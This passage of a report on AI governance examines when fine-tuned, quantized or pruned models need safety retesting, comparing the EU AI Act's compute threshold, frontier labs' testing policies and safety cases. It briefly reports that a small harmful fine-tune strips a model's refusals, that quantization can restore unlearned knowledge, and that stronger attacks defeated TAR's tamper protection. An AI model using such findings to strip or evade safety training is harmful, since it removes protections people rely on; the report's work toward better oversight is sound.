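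The Commission deliberately chose a high threshold. In its *General FAQ*, it explains that most fine-tuning and minor adaptations should not burden developers with a provider's obligations, and presents this as support for innovation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. Computation is also a practical measure, because a company can estimate it before training starts and doesn't need to agree with anyone on a test of behaviour.

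However, computation is a very weak measure of behavioural change. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning all the weights takes roughly as much computation per token as the original training, so the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens. Training on 100 harmful examples removed nearly all of this model's refusals. At 500 tokens per example and five passes, that is 250,000 tokens, or one 20-millionth of the threshold. Ordinary quantization involves no training, so it could never reach the threshold.

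The rule is more reasonable for deciding who must document a model, since a company that has added a third as much training has information that the original provider lacks. But it leaves a gap below the threshold, where the original provider has tested different weights and the company that changed them has no duty as a provider to test the new ones, unless the model becomes part of a system with its own obligations.

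### When frontier developers test again

Developers of the largest models follow their own written policies on testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. Early versions also tied the timing of these tests to training compute. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about OpenAI's first policy, describes a plan to test at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computation. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

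The time limits were useful because better fine-tuning or prompting can make a model more capable with hardly any extra computation. They also covered risks that arise without any update by the developer. For example, outside researchers found better attacks showing that TAR's protection was much weaker than it had seemed, although its weights had not changed.

More recent policies pay more attention to results. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's commitment to have company bodies review its response plan when a model reaches certain alert thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet new laws, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document covers models released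 to the public and, for some risks, models that only the company uses.

An older edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that such policies typically schedule tests during training and before and after deployment. These tests mainly look for new dangerous abilities. A quantized version of an approved model could refuse fewer harmful requests without gaining any new ability, so a rule that bases retesting on capabilities might not cover it.

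Published results can also come from a slightly different model than the one users get. In the system card for its 2024 model o1, OpenAI warned that the production model's scores could vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by publishing an identifier for every tested version and repeating the most important tests on the final version.

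### Keeping a safety case up to date

A safety case can help a developer work out which evidence a change has invalidated. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts fine-tuning and adding safeguards as part of development, so an argument that developing a system is safe has to cover both.

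The developer can keep the case current by linking every claim to its evidence and every piece of evidence to the version it came from. Suppose a company argues that its chatbot won't give users instructions for making a certain poison. It has three pieces of evidence: training made the model forget the recipe, the model refused in tests, and a separate filter blocks a list of chemical names. After 4-bit quantization, the first two need new tests, because rounding can restore forgotten knowledge and change refusals. A proof that the filter blocks every listed name still holds, but a filter that is itself a language model would need new tests too.

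The links also show when a small change affects much of the argument. If all three claims had relied on the same refusal test, one update would have left the company with no current evidence for any of them.

### Combining the triggers

Each trigger misses changes that another would catch.

| Trigger | Where it appears | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used | The EU's one-third threshold, OpenAI's first policy | A short harmful fine-tune, any quantization |
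| Intended purpose | The AI Act, the FDA's plans | Weaker refusals in a model with the same purpose |
| Measured behaviour | The FDA's acceptance criteria, Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Failures on inputs that nobody tested |
| Time since the last test | Anthropic's first policy | A harmful update made the day after a test |
| Conversion of the model | EASA's check of the inference model | New attacks on a model that hasn't changed |

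For proofs, a new verification can be required whenever the deployed file's hash or software version differs from the one in the certificate, unless the proof covers the change. This comparison takes almost no time.

For measured properties, a developer can use the same comparison to trigger a short, fixed set of tests. If the results differ from the reference version's by more than a preset limit, or if the change involved training, the developer runs the full set. The developer should also repeat the full set at regular intervals, adding any new attacks. The short set saves money but can miss a rare failure, so it should include prompts on which the model has nearly failed before.

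The table applies this to five common changes. "Outside checks" are the shields and other output checks described in the previous section.

| Change | What remains valid | What to rerun | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New number format | Proofs that cover the new format and its rounding; outside checks; differential privacy of the weights | Proofs in the new arithmetic; for language models, a paired comparison on the new hardware at realistic batch sizes | Hashes of the old and new files, number format, hardware, library versions |
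| 4-bit quantization | Proofs for a family or region that includes the rounded weights and covers any rounding of intermediate results; outside checks; privacy, if choosing the rounding used no private records | Proofs on the final file; tests of refusal, harmless requests and unlearned knowledge | Bits per layer, scale factors, rounding rule, sample data, hash of the final file |
| Pruning | Properties that hold by construction and that zero weights can't break, such as monotonicity; outside checks; privacy, if no private records were used | All proofs, including those that failed before; tests of refusal and general ability; any Lipschitz bound | Which weights were removed, any retraining, hash of the final file |
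| Low-rank fine-tuning on benign data | Proofs for a region that the final weights stay in; outside checks; privacy for earlier records that aren't in the new data | Other proofs, starting from the old ones where possible; refusal tests covering several behaviours, with several seeds when judging the recipe | Hashes of the original and final weights, data, rank, layers, learning rate, number of steps |
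| Continued training | Properties that hold by construction; region proofs, if training stayed inside; outside checks; privacy under the same condition as for fine-tuning | All other proofs; full tests of safety and dangerous capabilities, compared with the first approved version | Every version in the lineage, data, computation used, all test results including failed attempts |
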